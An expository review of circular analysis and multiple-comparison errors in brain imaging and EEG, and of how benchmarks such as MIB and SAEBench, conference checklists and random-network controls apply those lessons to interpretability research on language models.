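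A strict threshold doesn't solve the problem even when the selected region is truly active. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They located the region by comparing A with D, with a correction for multiple comparisons, and then tested whether it responded more to A than to B. The test should have given a false positive in about 5 of 100 runs, but it did so in 20. Voxels at the edge of the region had been more likely to pass the threshold if noise raised their response to A. Kriegeskorte and colleagues called circularity "the error that beautifies results" and suspected that it helped papers get published.

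Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, began with results that looked too good. One study of 13 people, for example, had found a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in a single brain region. Unreliable measurements limit how high a correlation should be:

expected observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

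Vul and colleagues estimated the reliability of personality questionnaires at no more than about 0.8 and that of fMRI at about 0.7. At those reliabilities, even a perfect relationship should give an observed correlation of only about 0.74 on average, but many published correlations were higher.

The papers' methods sections were often too brief to explain the implausibly high correlations, so Vul and colleagues emailed questions about 55 articles and got answers about 53. In 28 of these, the researchers had picked voxels for their correlation with the personality or emotion measure, then used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels. Most of the implausibly high correlations came from these 28 articles.

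One study of jealousy shows how the error can also produce a false contrast between men and women. Activity in one region correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. In a second region, the correlation was 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. The researchers had chosen the first region for its correlation in men and the second for its correlation in women, so both high values came from the data used for selection. Vul and colleagues point out that random data could produce the same pattern.

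The most famous demonstration from 2009 concerned the other mistake, failing to correct for multiple comparisons. Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) recounts that some of the fish's voxels appeared active before the researchers applied standard corrections, and none did afterward. The demonstration is a strong argument for correcting thresholds, but it doesn't address the inflated correlations that researchers can still report after correcting them.

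### What the replies got right

Vul and colleagues originally titled their article "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience", and the journal published it with several replies. Matthew Lieberman, who had co-written the study of social rejection, replied with two colleagues in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009). They argued that searching the whole brain for correlations is a valid one-step test, and that Vul and colleagues had asked researchers only how they described and plotted their results afterwards. They also found clerical errors in an early version of the survey's results, and Vul and colleagues corrected them.

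Their defence works for the claim that some relationship exists, provided the search used a proper threshold. It doesn't justify the size of the correlation, and readers naturally take 0.88 to mean a very strong relationship.

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but blamed small samples and strict thresholds more than circularity. In the example with 16 people, a simple correction for multiple comparisons divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the 10,000 voxels, so a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to pass. If the true correlation were 0.5, every voxel that passed would greatly exaggerate it. With 100 people, a correlation of about 0.44 would be enough to pass. A field could therefore stop double dipping and still publish inflated correlations, unless it also scanned more people or estimated the size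 of the correlations in new data.

Other critics disputed whether the article had revealed anything new. *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"* (Nichols and Poline, 2009) describes the argument as overstated and its main points as already familiar to neuroimaging researchers. It also objects to the demand that researchers retract or restate their results. *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion"* (2009) describes the problem as ordinary selection bias, which is not unique to fMRI. Both are probably right about the statistics, but the survey suggests that many researchers made the mistake even though the problem was familiar.

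### Errors in standard procedures

Researchers later found problems that a careful individual could easily miss. Many researchers protect against false positives by requiring active voxels to form a cluster of a minimum size. In 2016, Anders Eklund and colleagues tested how well common software controlled false positives. Yeung (2024), in *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)*, reports their results for a popular rule, which requires *p* < 0.001 in at least ten neighbouring voxels. With most of the software, this rule had a 60 to 90% chance of producing at least one false cluster somewhere in the brain, when researchers usually aim for 5%. One program for choosing the minimum cluster size also contained a bug that made its corrections too weak.

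In 2020, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave many research teams the same brain scans and the same questions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites the study for its finding that the teams reached different results. Results can differ even if no team makes an error, because an fMRI analysis involves many defensible choices. But a researcher who tries several analyses and reports the most favourable one is also double dipping, by selecting analyses rather than voxels.

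### When researchers may use data twice

A researcher can select and test on the same dataset if the test takes the selection into account, so the slogan that nobody may use the same data twice is too simple. Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021), in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, point out that even the ordinary *t*-test uses one sample to calculate both an average and its uncertainty. The test is valid because statisticians worked out how the result behaves when both numbers come from the same data.

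This objection applies more to the slogan than to the original critique. Kriegeskorte and colleagues had condemned reusing data only where the result would depend on the selection if there were no true effect. The results of the 28 studies that Vul and colleagues identified depended on selection in this way, and the studies did not account for it.

A method from electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from electrodes on the scalp, legitimately uses the same data twice. Researchers often compare the brain's response to two conditions within a short time window. A window fixed in advance can miss the response because its timing can vary. Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, show two very similar experiments by the same team in which the response peaked about 200 milliseconds apart. Picking the window where the conditions differ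 most, then testing that difference, would be circular. Bowman and colleagues instead combine the two conditions, pick the window where the combined response is strongest, and test the difference there.

The weights in the combined average matter if the conditions have different numbers of trials. Let *N*<sub>A</sub> and *N*<sub>B</sub> be those numbers, *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub> the weights, and σ² the noise variance of a single trial. If the trials are independent, the covariance between the combined average and the difference A − B is

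σ² (*w*<sub>A</sub>/*N*<sub>A</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>/*N*<sub>B</sub>)

With 30 trials of A, 60 of B and equal weights, the covariance is positive (σ²/120), so a window that looks strong because of noise will also tend to bias the comparison toward A. Averaging all 90 trials gives weights of 1/3 and 2/3, which makes the covariance zero. Kriegeskorte and colleagues had listed equal trial numbers as one requirement for this kind of selection to be safe. Bowman and colleagues proved that researchers can drop this requirement if they average over all trials.

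Interpretability researchers could use the same idea. Choosing a layer because its activations are large across all texts would usually be less risky than choosing it because a probe scored well on it, but they would still have to check that the selection was independent of the test.

### How the field tried to change practice

Reformers used reporting guidelines, journal policy and teaching materials. Guidelines for reporting fMRI studies had recommended since 2008 that researchers label uncorrected results as uncorrected. The Organization for Human Brain Mapping later issued broader recommendations, known as COBIDAS, and a follow-up for EEG and related methods that warned specifically about double dipping. In 2016, the journal *NeuroImage: Clinical* announced that it would not consider papers that draw conclusions from uncorrected *p*-values. Kriegeskorte's slides and simulation for teaching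 about circular analysis are available from MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge.

Makin and Orban de Xivry included circular analysis in their list of ten mistakes, which they wrote mainly for reviewers. They advise reviewers to be suspicious of implausibly large effects and to ask why the selection should be independent of the result. If the answer is unclear, reviewers can ask for a simulation on noise. They note that all ten mistakes were well known and still appeared in journals.

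Software defaults may have more influence than advice, because a single default can affect thousands of analyses. Yeung found that 44 of 152 recent papers used preset corrected thresholds and that 14 others let a program calculate the minimum cluster size. The bug that Eklund and colleagues found shows the risk of trusting software, because it made the program's corrections too weak. Yeung's figures suggest that researchers rely on what their software offers, but they don't measure how much published results have improved because of better defaults.

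Researchers also began to share more data through public archives such as OpenNeuro and NeuroVault, so that others can rerun an analysis with different choices. But an archive doesn't give anyone a reason to do so. A University of Liverpool group that published all its recordings remarked that researchers will rarely want to audit each other's files.

Some papers now explain why their analysis is not circular:

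- *Choosing regions blind.* *Racial Bias in Neural Response for Pain Is Modulated by Minimal Group* raises the "voodoo correlations" in its section on limitations, and answers that the researchers chose their regions without looking at the correlations.
- *Avoiding selection.* For *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a study of memory, the researchers cite the COBIDAS follow-up and explain that they analysed connections across the whole brain. The most active regions turned out to be almost absent from the networks they found, so selecting those regions first would have given very different results.
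- *Arguing that the selection was harmless.* *Alpha/beta power decreases track the fidelity of stimulus-specific information* has a "note on circularity". It defends regions chosen from the data on the ground that one of the two measures under comparison carries no information about the stimulus. The evidence for that absence is only moderate, so this defence is weaker than the other two.

These researchers evidently expected readers to ask about circularity, and a methodological norm should create that expectation. But three papers that discuss the problem cannot show how many others ignore it.

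### What the audits found

The best test of the reforms would be to repeat the 2008 survey with recent papers, but nobody seems to have published such a repeat. In a letter ten years later, the psychologist Katherine Button still used the original 42% to show how common circular analysis was, according to Scientifically Sound's *Double dipping in science* (2019). The later audits cover related problems or much smaller areas of research.

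Yeung examined how researchers use a 2009 article in which Matthew Lieberman and William Cunningham defended lenient thresholds. They argued that later studies can correct a false positive, while an effect that researchers miss may never be studied again. They suggested accepting *p* < 0.005 in at least 10 or 20 neighbouring voxels. Of the 225 research papers from 2019 to 2022 that cited the article, 152 did so to justify a threshold. Only 30 of the 152 (19.7%) strictly followed the recommendation. Another 78 used a different uncorrected threshold, and 51 of those gave no reason for the change. The remaining 44 used a corrected threshold, which they did not need the article to justify.

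The 19.7% reflects loose citation rather than lax standards, since many of the 78 papers chose the stricter *p* < 0.001. Still, 11 of them combined it with a minimum of ten voxels, the rule that Eklund and colleagues had found unreliable several years earlier. Lieberman and Cunningham's numbers also came from a simulation with one voxel size and one amount of smoothing, and none of the 108 papers with uncorrected thresholds matched the simulation in voxel size, smoothing and threshold together. As with control tasks, a citation is poor evidence of what the researchers did.

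Papers that cite a defence of lenient thresholds are also an unusual sample. Yeung mentions an earlier estimate that only 4.4% of task-based fMRI papers from 2017 relied solely on uncorrected results, so correction had become normal by then. However, Wilson and Schneck (2020), in *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia*, assessed 561 analyses from 86 studies of how the brain reorganises language after a stroke and found "pervasive" weaknesses in correcting for multiple comparisons. The studies they reviewed go back to 1995, so the overall finding can't show whether practice improved after 2009.

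The Liverpool group checked its own work for double dipping in *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* (Makin, Tyson-Carr and colleagues, 2022), which collected ten years of its EEG experiments on how the brain responds to symmetrical patterns. (This is Alexis Makin, not Tamar Makin, who co-wrote the list for reviewers.) In the original studies, the group had sometimes chosen electrodes after seeing the data, so it recalculated everything with three fixed sets of electrodes. The basic response was stable, with 169 to 177 of the 249 average responses significant, depending on the set.

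The differences between experimental conditions, which often supported a paper's main conclusion, were less stable. With the original electrodes, 38 of 40 were significant, compared with 33, 35 and 29 for the three fixed sets. Some of this fall may reflect weaker measurement rather than earlier double dipping. The set with only 29 significant effects averaged 16 electrodes across the back of the head, where the basic response was also much smaller. The other two sets are a fairer test, and suggest that three to five of the 38 effects depended on the choice of electrodes. Makin and colleagues gave themselves a B+. A group that volunteers for such an audit may be more careful than most, so its error rate is a poor estimate of the field's.

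### A circle that new data cannot break

Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, uses the word "circular" for a different mistake. Network neuroscientists describe the brain as a network of connected regions and look for patterns in this network. To test whether a pattern matters, they compare the brain with random networks that share some of its basic properties. If the random networks lack a known property that produces the pattern, the pattern will almost always pass the test, and the researcher will present old knowledge as a discovery.

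For example, researchers have given much attention to the brain's "small-world" structure, in which most regions have closely interconnected neighbours but any two regions are only a few steps apart. Neuroscientists already knew that the brain has modules, or clusters of densely connected regions, and a modular network is automatically a small world. Yet many tests compared the brain with random networks that matched its number of connections per region but had no modules.

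Rubinov illustrates the effect with an artificial network and a made-up measure of how easily its core can be controlled. The network scored 3.02, which was significantly higher than random networks without modules (median 2.72, *p* < 0.01) but not significantly higher than random networks with the same modules (median 3.00, *p* = 0.36).

In a sample of network studies from ten journals over five years, 56% had at least one analysis of this kind. Extrapolating to a decade gives more than 3,000 affected studies. Rubinov calls this a rough estimate and did not assess how many main conclusions these analyses undermine. Judging whether a study has such an analysis is also harder than it was in the 2008 survey, because it requires deciding which existing knowledge a fair comparison should include.

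Noise doesn't cause this mistake, so collecting new data won't reveal it. Interpretability researchers know it as the use of a weak baseline, such as guessing for Méloux and colleagues' sentiment probes or random directions for the J-lens.

### What carries over to artificial networks

Interpretability researchers have less excuse for double dipping than neuroscientists, because they can easily get new texts for testing a language model. The Liverpool group calculated that it needed 38 volunteers to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-microvolt response, but its typical experiment had 24. Setting some of them aside for a second test would have made the response even harder to detect.

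Testing on new texts shows only whether a finding holds for other inputs to the same network, which is like scanning one person many times. To learn whether it holds for networks in general, a researcher needs other networks, trained from different random seeds or with different designs, and these can cost far more than new texts.

Random controls are also easier to run on artificial networks. A neuroscientist can shuffle the labels on a set of scans but cannot erase everything a person's brain has learned, whereas a researcher can do this to an artificial network with one command.

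A random network is a harder test than a dead salmon. The salmon's brain contained only measurement noise, so correcting for multiple comparisons was enough to remove the false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that some components of a random BERT correlated with the sentiment of film reviews at *p* < 0.05, and a standard correction would probably remove these weak correlations too. But a random network also preserves real information about its input, and correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't remove the effects of that information.

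Researchers can also check nearly everything inside an artificial network. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) therefore proposes that neuroscientists try their methods on such networks before trusting them on brains. This would help interpretability too, because a decoding method that gives misleading results on a network researchers can inspect this closely probably needs a better control in both fields.

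Several explanations can fit a network even when researchers have access to every activation. Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they infer what someone is thinking from an active brain region, because most regions take part in several functions. Méloux and colleagues distinguish two sources of the problem in artificial networks. With probes, saliency maps and SAEs, the observations often don't rule out enough explanations, and limiting the kinds that researchers will accept can help. With circuits, the network itself may contain several routes that are each sufficient for the same behaviour. More data cannot separate these routes, as in the tiny network with two identical units, but the right intervention sometimes can.

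## Benchmarks, checklists and review as ways to enforce standards

Interpretability has no journal that could set rules for the field, as *NeuroImage: Clinical* did for brain imaging, and some of its best-known papers have appeared only on company websites. Other groups can still make a check hard to omit. Benchmark organisers can run it on every entry, developers of widely used software can make it the default, and conferences can ask about it on a form that every author must complete.

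### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, wanted to replace the ad hoc tests that researchers had used to compare new methods with old ones. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding where a network stores a particular variable. Both use the same four tasks:

- indirect object identification (IOI), the task with Mary and John;
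- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits;
- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, which the prompt itself states;
- multiple-choice science questions from school exams, known as ARC.

Many researchers had studied the first two tasks, and Mueller and colleagues added the others because almost nobody had studied them. The second track also includes questions about cities from an older benchmark, RAVEL. Four of the models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The fifth seems to be a small network that Mueller and colleagues trained to perform IOI with a circuit they designed.

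Entrants develop a method on public data and upload the result, which the benchmark's software scores on private test data. Entrants can't select a circuit for its score on the test prompts because they never see them, which prevents the double dipping that neuroscientists had struggled with.

For a circuit *C* in a network *N*, the score starts from faithfulness:

*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

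Here *m* is the logit difference, and ∅ is the network with every component disabled. Miller and colleagues had found that faithfulness depends on what replaces the disabled activations. Mueller and colleagues took the replacements from one fixed altered version of each prompt, and chose the logit difference on Zhang and Nanda's advice. Entrants therefore can't choose settings that make their results look better, but the leaderboard doesn't show whether the ranking would change under different settings.

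A method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections upwards. If *k* is the share of connections in the circuit *Cₖ*, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ *f*(*Cₖ*) d*k*  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*Cₖ*)| d*k*

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the average faithfulness across circuit sizes, and higher is better. CMD, the circuit–model distance, is the average gap from a faithfulness of 1, and lower is better. Suppose a method's circuits recover 50% of the network's preference at half of the sizes and 150% at the other half. Its CPR is 1, the same as a perfect copy of the network, but its CMD is 0.5. Researchers had used "faithfulness" both for finding components that help with a task and for describing everything the network does. Mueller and colleagues separated these goals and gave each its own score. Scores above 100%, which Miller and colleagues had found, still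 raise a method's CPR.

The table shows some results on IOI. The last column gives the AUROC for identifying the known circuit's connections in the small artificial network.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | AUROC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Activation patching, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, stepping through inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
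| Attribution patching, stepping through activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate what activation patching would find, which takes far fewer runs of the network. Mueller and colleagues concluded that the version of attribution patching that steps through inputs performed best on average. The information flow routes method involves no intervention and includes a connection if one component's output closely resembles the next one's input.

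The random circuits are a useful control because they show what score a method would get with no information. On Llama, information flow routes had a CMD of 0.84 on IOI, worse than the 0.74 for random circuits. The known circuit is a harder test. Patching one connection at a time got the best CMD on GPT-2, yet it ranked the connections of the known circuit worse than chance. This may be because Mueller and colleagues ran this slow method on fewer examples. But information flow routes matched one of the best methods on the known circuit while doing far worse on CMD, so a good CMD is not reliable evidence that a method has found the right connections. The known circuit comes from a single small artificial network, which isn't enough to decide which score to trust.

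### Locating a variable

In the second track, a researcher proposes that the network computes some intermediate variable and says where it is stored. When adding 17 and 25, for instance, the network might store whether to carry a one. To test this, the benchmark's software replaces the stored value with the value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the researcher has found the right place, the network should now answer 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

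The table gives scores for Llama, averaged over layers.

| What the method swaps | Position of right answer, colours | Position of right answer, science | Country of a city | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained with DAS | 78 | 74 | 54 | 52 |
| Selected neurons | 57 | 69 | 52 | 52 |
| Selected principal components | 65 | 72 | 51 | 47 |
| Selected SAE features | 56 | 55 | 51 | 41 |
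| The whole activation | 49 | 47 | 48 | 35 |

DAS usually did best, and SAE features were generally no better than neurons. This agrees with AxBench, but DAS has an advantage because it uses labelled examples to build directions that maximise the score used to compare the methods, while the others can only choose among existing neurons, components or features.

No method did well at finding the carried one in addition, and on Gemma the scores were at chance. The methods may have failed, or the networks may not add by carrying, in which case even a perfect method should score poorly. Ranking methods by how well they find a variable requires some assurance that the network contains it.

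### What the first competition enforced

The BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition based on MIB in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams entered ten methods. Two of the teams shared most of their members, and a third included two of the organisers, so the benchmark had not yet attracted much of the field.

BlackboxNLP required teams in the final ranking to have results on at least three of the less compute-intensive settings: IOI on GPT-2, IOI on Qwen, and the colour questions on Qwen. All three teams in the circuit track complied, and two of them have results for only these three settings. None has a result for the known circuit, which was not required. The competition enforced its rules but little beyond them, although Arad and colleagues point out that some teams may have lacked the hardware or the time to do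 more.

The other track's rules lacked a needed control. One team extended DAS with non-linear functions, which on Llama raised the score for a city's country from 58 to 70 and for its continent from 75 to 84, but made almost no difference to the score for the carried one in addition. Arad and colleagues warn that such a flexible method can find nearly any variable, "including those that are not in the model itself". They compare this with the old problem of probes that memorise, and ask for more controls.

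Yonatan Belinkov, who wrote the 2021 survey of probing, helped to create both MIB and the competition, so the organisers knew about control tasks. But the main results of MIB include no counterpart to them, and no network with random weights. Makelov and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that testing a method on random weights could be informative, when DAS found a strong direction in a layer of random numbers. Adding such a test to MIB would take some thought, because the scoring in this track discards every example that the network gets wrong, and a fully random network gets almost everything wrong. The organisers could randomise a single layer, as Makelov and colleagues did, or ask entrants to locate a made-up variable that the network has no reason to compute.

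### SAEBench and its audit

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, built a benchmark for SAEs alone. Alongside reconstruction, the usual measure, it has seven other metrics, including sparse probing, automated interpretability and the editing of facts about cities. Two of the metrics were new:

- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which, for example, every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. The test removes the SAE features most closely tied to gender and measures how much better the classifier becomes at recognising the profession.
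- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) removes the features tied to one profession and checks that the probe for that profession gets worse while the others do not.

Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. SAEs that reconstructed activations well did not reliably do well on other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, did best on five of the eight metrics at typical settings. A developer who looked only at reconstruction would have rejected them, because they reconstructed activations slightly worse than some other designs.

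SAEBench made it routine to report several metrics and a comparison with principal components, but it didn't make randomised controls routine. Karvonen and colleagues did run one, which they credit to Heap and colleagues' paper from two months earlier, but it appears in an appendix and isn't one of the eight metrics. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy with random weights. The SAEs from the trained network did much better on sparse probing and SCR and slightly better on automated interpretability, but worse on TPP. They advised against treating the TPP result as a flaw in the metric, because probes on a random network start from a lower accuracy, which makes the changes hard to compare.

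That was a fair objection, but a later audit found other problems with TPP. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), David Chanin, who had co-written SAEBench, calls it the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs. Chanin checked six of its evaluations by repeating them on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracking scores as SAEs trained, and using artificial data with 16,384 known features.

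With 50 features removed, one SAE's TPP score averaged 0.094 over repeated runs, but two SAEs' scores would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to separate them reliably. Karvonen and colleagues wanted every metric to be deterministic. Fixing the seed achieves that but hides this noise. With 500 features removed, both TPP and SCR scores got worse as SAEs trained, so an untrained SAE would score better than a trained one.

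The artificial data gave the strongest evidence, because Chanin could build a perfect SAE from the true features. On SCR at its usual setting, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than this perfect one. With 500 features removed, the rank correlation between SCR and the recovery of true features was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score lower. For TPP at its usual setting, the correlation was −0.03. Sparse probing did much better, at about 0.5 to 0.9 for features that the SAEs were large enough to learn. Real language models may differ from the artificial data, but using a metric that ranks a perfect SAE below imperfect ones on simple data needs a good justification.

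Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP. Most of the other metrics can distinguish very different SAEs but not small variations on one design, which are what developers usually compare. Across four versions of Matryoshka SAEs, only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different version came out best in each of three training runs. A developer who benchmarked only one training run of each version could have reported an improvement that was due only to the random seed.

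SAEBench's most reliable metric came from critics of SAEs. After the benchmark was published, its developers added a version of sparse probing based on the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues instead of five datasets. The critique thus became a test that others run by default, which is rare. But the score measures only the accuracy of a probe on SAE features, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had asked whether such a probe beats an ordinary one. A developer can therefore raise the score without learning whether the SAE probe is better.

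### Defaults and teaching

Most people who run SAEBench probably keep its default settings, and even Chanin's audit mostly did. Karvonen and colleagues designed it so that one script runs everything, in under two hours per SAE on an ordinary graphics card. Anyone who runs it gets the comparison with principal components without having to think of it. But a flawed metric in the script also ends up in every paper that uses it, much as the bug in brain-imaging software spread mistakes.

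Computing time limits which baselines developers can make the default. A random circuit takes seconds to generate, so MIB can include one for every task, but no script can train an SAE on a random network in two hours.

Courses and guides have a similar influence on people who haven't yet formed habits. Lan and colleagues single out ARENA, a public curriculum on the field's experimental methods, and Neel Nanda's written advice on good experiments. They think these have helped newcomers a great deal but don't give anyone a way to audit a finished study. A student who copies an exercise also copies its choice of controls. It would be worth checking which controls the ARENA exercises include, because many newcomers will treat them as standard.

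Teaching material can also leave out history, as the tutorials that begin in 2021 do. Tutorials don't need a reviewer's approval, so their authors can correct mistakes quickly, but nobody can require them to.

### What conferences ask

Conferences already have checklists. The Association for Computational Linguistics publishes each paper's completed checklist alongside it, including the one for the proposal that Lan and colleagues presented at its main conference in July 2026. These checklists have to suit every kind of language research, so they are a poor place for specific questions such as whether a probe had a control task.

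A specialised workshop can be more specific. For its 2026 meeting, BlackboxNLP opened a special track on reproducibility and reliability in interpretability. The accompanying BlackboxNLP Reproducibility Challenge invited researchers to test published results, and its first suggestion was to examine the strength of the baselines, "including random and trivial baselines". This leaves the checking to volunteers after publication. The original authors can still omit a baseline, but someone else is now more likely to add it and publish the result. Replicators also gain a publication, which they usually lack.

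Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that papers about circuits and features make causal claims without stating the assumptions behind them, and they want authors to be responsible for stating these assumptions. For example, a researcher who concludes that a component matters for a behaviour because patching it changes the output is assuming that the patch didn't activate an otherwise dormant pathway, as it did in the example by Makelov and colleagues. Lin and Liu borrow the idea from economics, where authors who make causal claims normally explain why their data can support them. Economists still dispute such claims, but readers know which assumptions to challenge.

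Lin and Liu's protocol has five requirements. Authors should say in the abstract whether the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions in a numbered section, test each assumption or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption failed. Lin and Liu ask NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML and similar conferences to add the protocol to their checklists.

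Lin and Liu support the proposal with two audits. In the main one, a single coder read ten papers chosen to cover four kinds of method. None had a section on assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as if it established the cause, and three more did so in part. In the second audit, two coders worked independently on 30 papers. Again, none had a section on assumptions, and between 19 and 26 relied on a score in this way, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders.

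The second audit is much weaker than its size suggests. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract can't contain a numbered section, so they could hardly have found one. They also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu attribute this to unclear papers, but it could equally reflect unclear coding rules. The ten full readings are better evidence, though the sample was small and one coder chose it non-randomly. Lin and Liu also make at least one error about what they audited, saying that Anthropic's 2023 SAEs came from GPT-2 when they came from a one-layer transformer.

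The case for stating assumptions still holds, and doing so takes perhaps a page. Enforcing the requirement would be harder, because a reviewer can easily see whether a paper has an assumptions section but needs expertise to judge whether it lists the assumptions that matter. Lin and Liu admit that authors might fill the section with boilerplate. Their rule also applies only to causal claims, so authors could avoid it by writing "is associated with" and leaving readers to infer causation.

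### Reviewing that doesn't stop

Lan and colleagues think it is too early to write firm rules, and that researchers should first collect what they already know. Much criticism of interpretability papers is in forum comments, Discord messages and private letters, where few people find it. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for failed replications, small counterexamples and partial results, attached to the claims they concern. If the same advice kept proving useful, users would turn it into guidelines that anyone could challenge and revise. Another part of the system would trace each claim back to the experiments and earlier claims it depends on, so that readers could see which claims are affected when an experiment or earlier claim fails.

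They take two of their models from medicine and biology. GRADE rates how certain the evidence from clinical studies is. MIAME lists the minimum that biologists must report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once, so that others can interpret and repeat it. A reporting rule like MIAME would address Miller and colleagues' complaint, since a reader can't interpret a circuit's faithfulness without knowing what replaced the disabled parts. A rating system like GRADE would need a rule for how much a result counts when it passes one control and fails another, and researchers working on probing in 2020 never agreed on one.

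Lan and colleagues already offer some broad guidelines. One, citing Adebayo and colleagues, is to run a method on "null baselines", such as random models or scrambled labels, and verify that the results get worse. This advice is good but omits Binder and colleagues' warning that a method that returned random dots would pass this test. Lan and colleagues expect the guidelines to become more detailed with use. They also want them to stay minimal, and warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality.

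The platform is weak because nobody has to use it. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on active participation, and replication groups already find that such work earns little credit. A guideline would gain force only if reviewers cited it when asking for changes. Lan and colleagues hope that reviewers from outside the field will do this, which is plausible because a reviewer who lacks the experience to recognize a good circuit can still ask for the result on a random network.

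### The case for waiting

Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic doubt that interpretability is ready for standard measurements. In their March 2024 essay *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, they argue that young sciences usually begin with observations, just as biologists had to see cells before they could count them. Interpretability researchers still disagree on whether "features" are the right unit, and choosing a score means acting as if they had settled such questions.

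A single number also leaves out most of what it summarises. Olah and Jermyn describe papers that define a metric, claim that it corresponds to some property and measure it carefully, with error bars, without establishing that it tracks the property. They call this a kind of "Cargo-Cult Science" and give an example from their own work. A change to how they trained SAEs looked promising in the summary statistics, and they discovered that the statistics were misleading only when they inspected the features.

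One proposed alternative to statistical significance is the "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that it can't be noise or a product of the instrument. For example, when Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope in the seventeenth century, he didn't need a statistical test to show they were real.

Christopher Potts, the AxBench adviser, sympathises with this view but worries about where it leads. Potts began in linguistics, where Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program is still called a program after thirty years. Potts argues that without benchmarks, popular groups get attention whatever they do, while everyone else must keep justifying their assumptions. An unfashionable idea that does well on a benchmark is likely to get a hearing. Potts concedes that benchmarks can also lead people to refine old ideas rather than try new ones, and suggests replacing benchmarks often to counter this.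 A small team built AxBench in a few months with little money, and Potts thinks a company like Anthropic could afford a new benchmark every week.

The first benchmarks provide evidence for both sides. SCR and TPP come close to what Olah and Jermyn feared, because researchers carefully computed them on hundreds of SAEs before anyone knew that a perfect SAE could score below a worse one. But Chanin found this flaw through more measurement, using data where the right answer was known. Inspecting features by eye hadn't exposed it. The MIB competition let outside teams show that their methods worked, but most entries refined or combined existing methods, as Potts would have predicted.

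Olah and Jermyn's own test also needs a control. They write that a striking pattern counts only if it can't have come from another source. In saliency maps, for example, they say much of the structure comes from the image. Ten months later, Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on random networks also produce features that are easy to explain, because the structure comes from the text. Researchers who distrust every metric can still train an SAE on a random network and read its features alongside those from the trained network.
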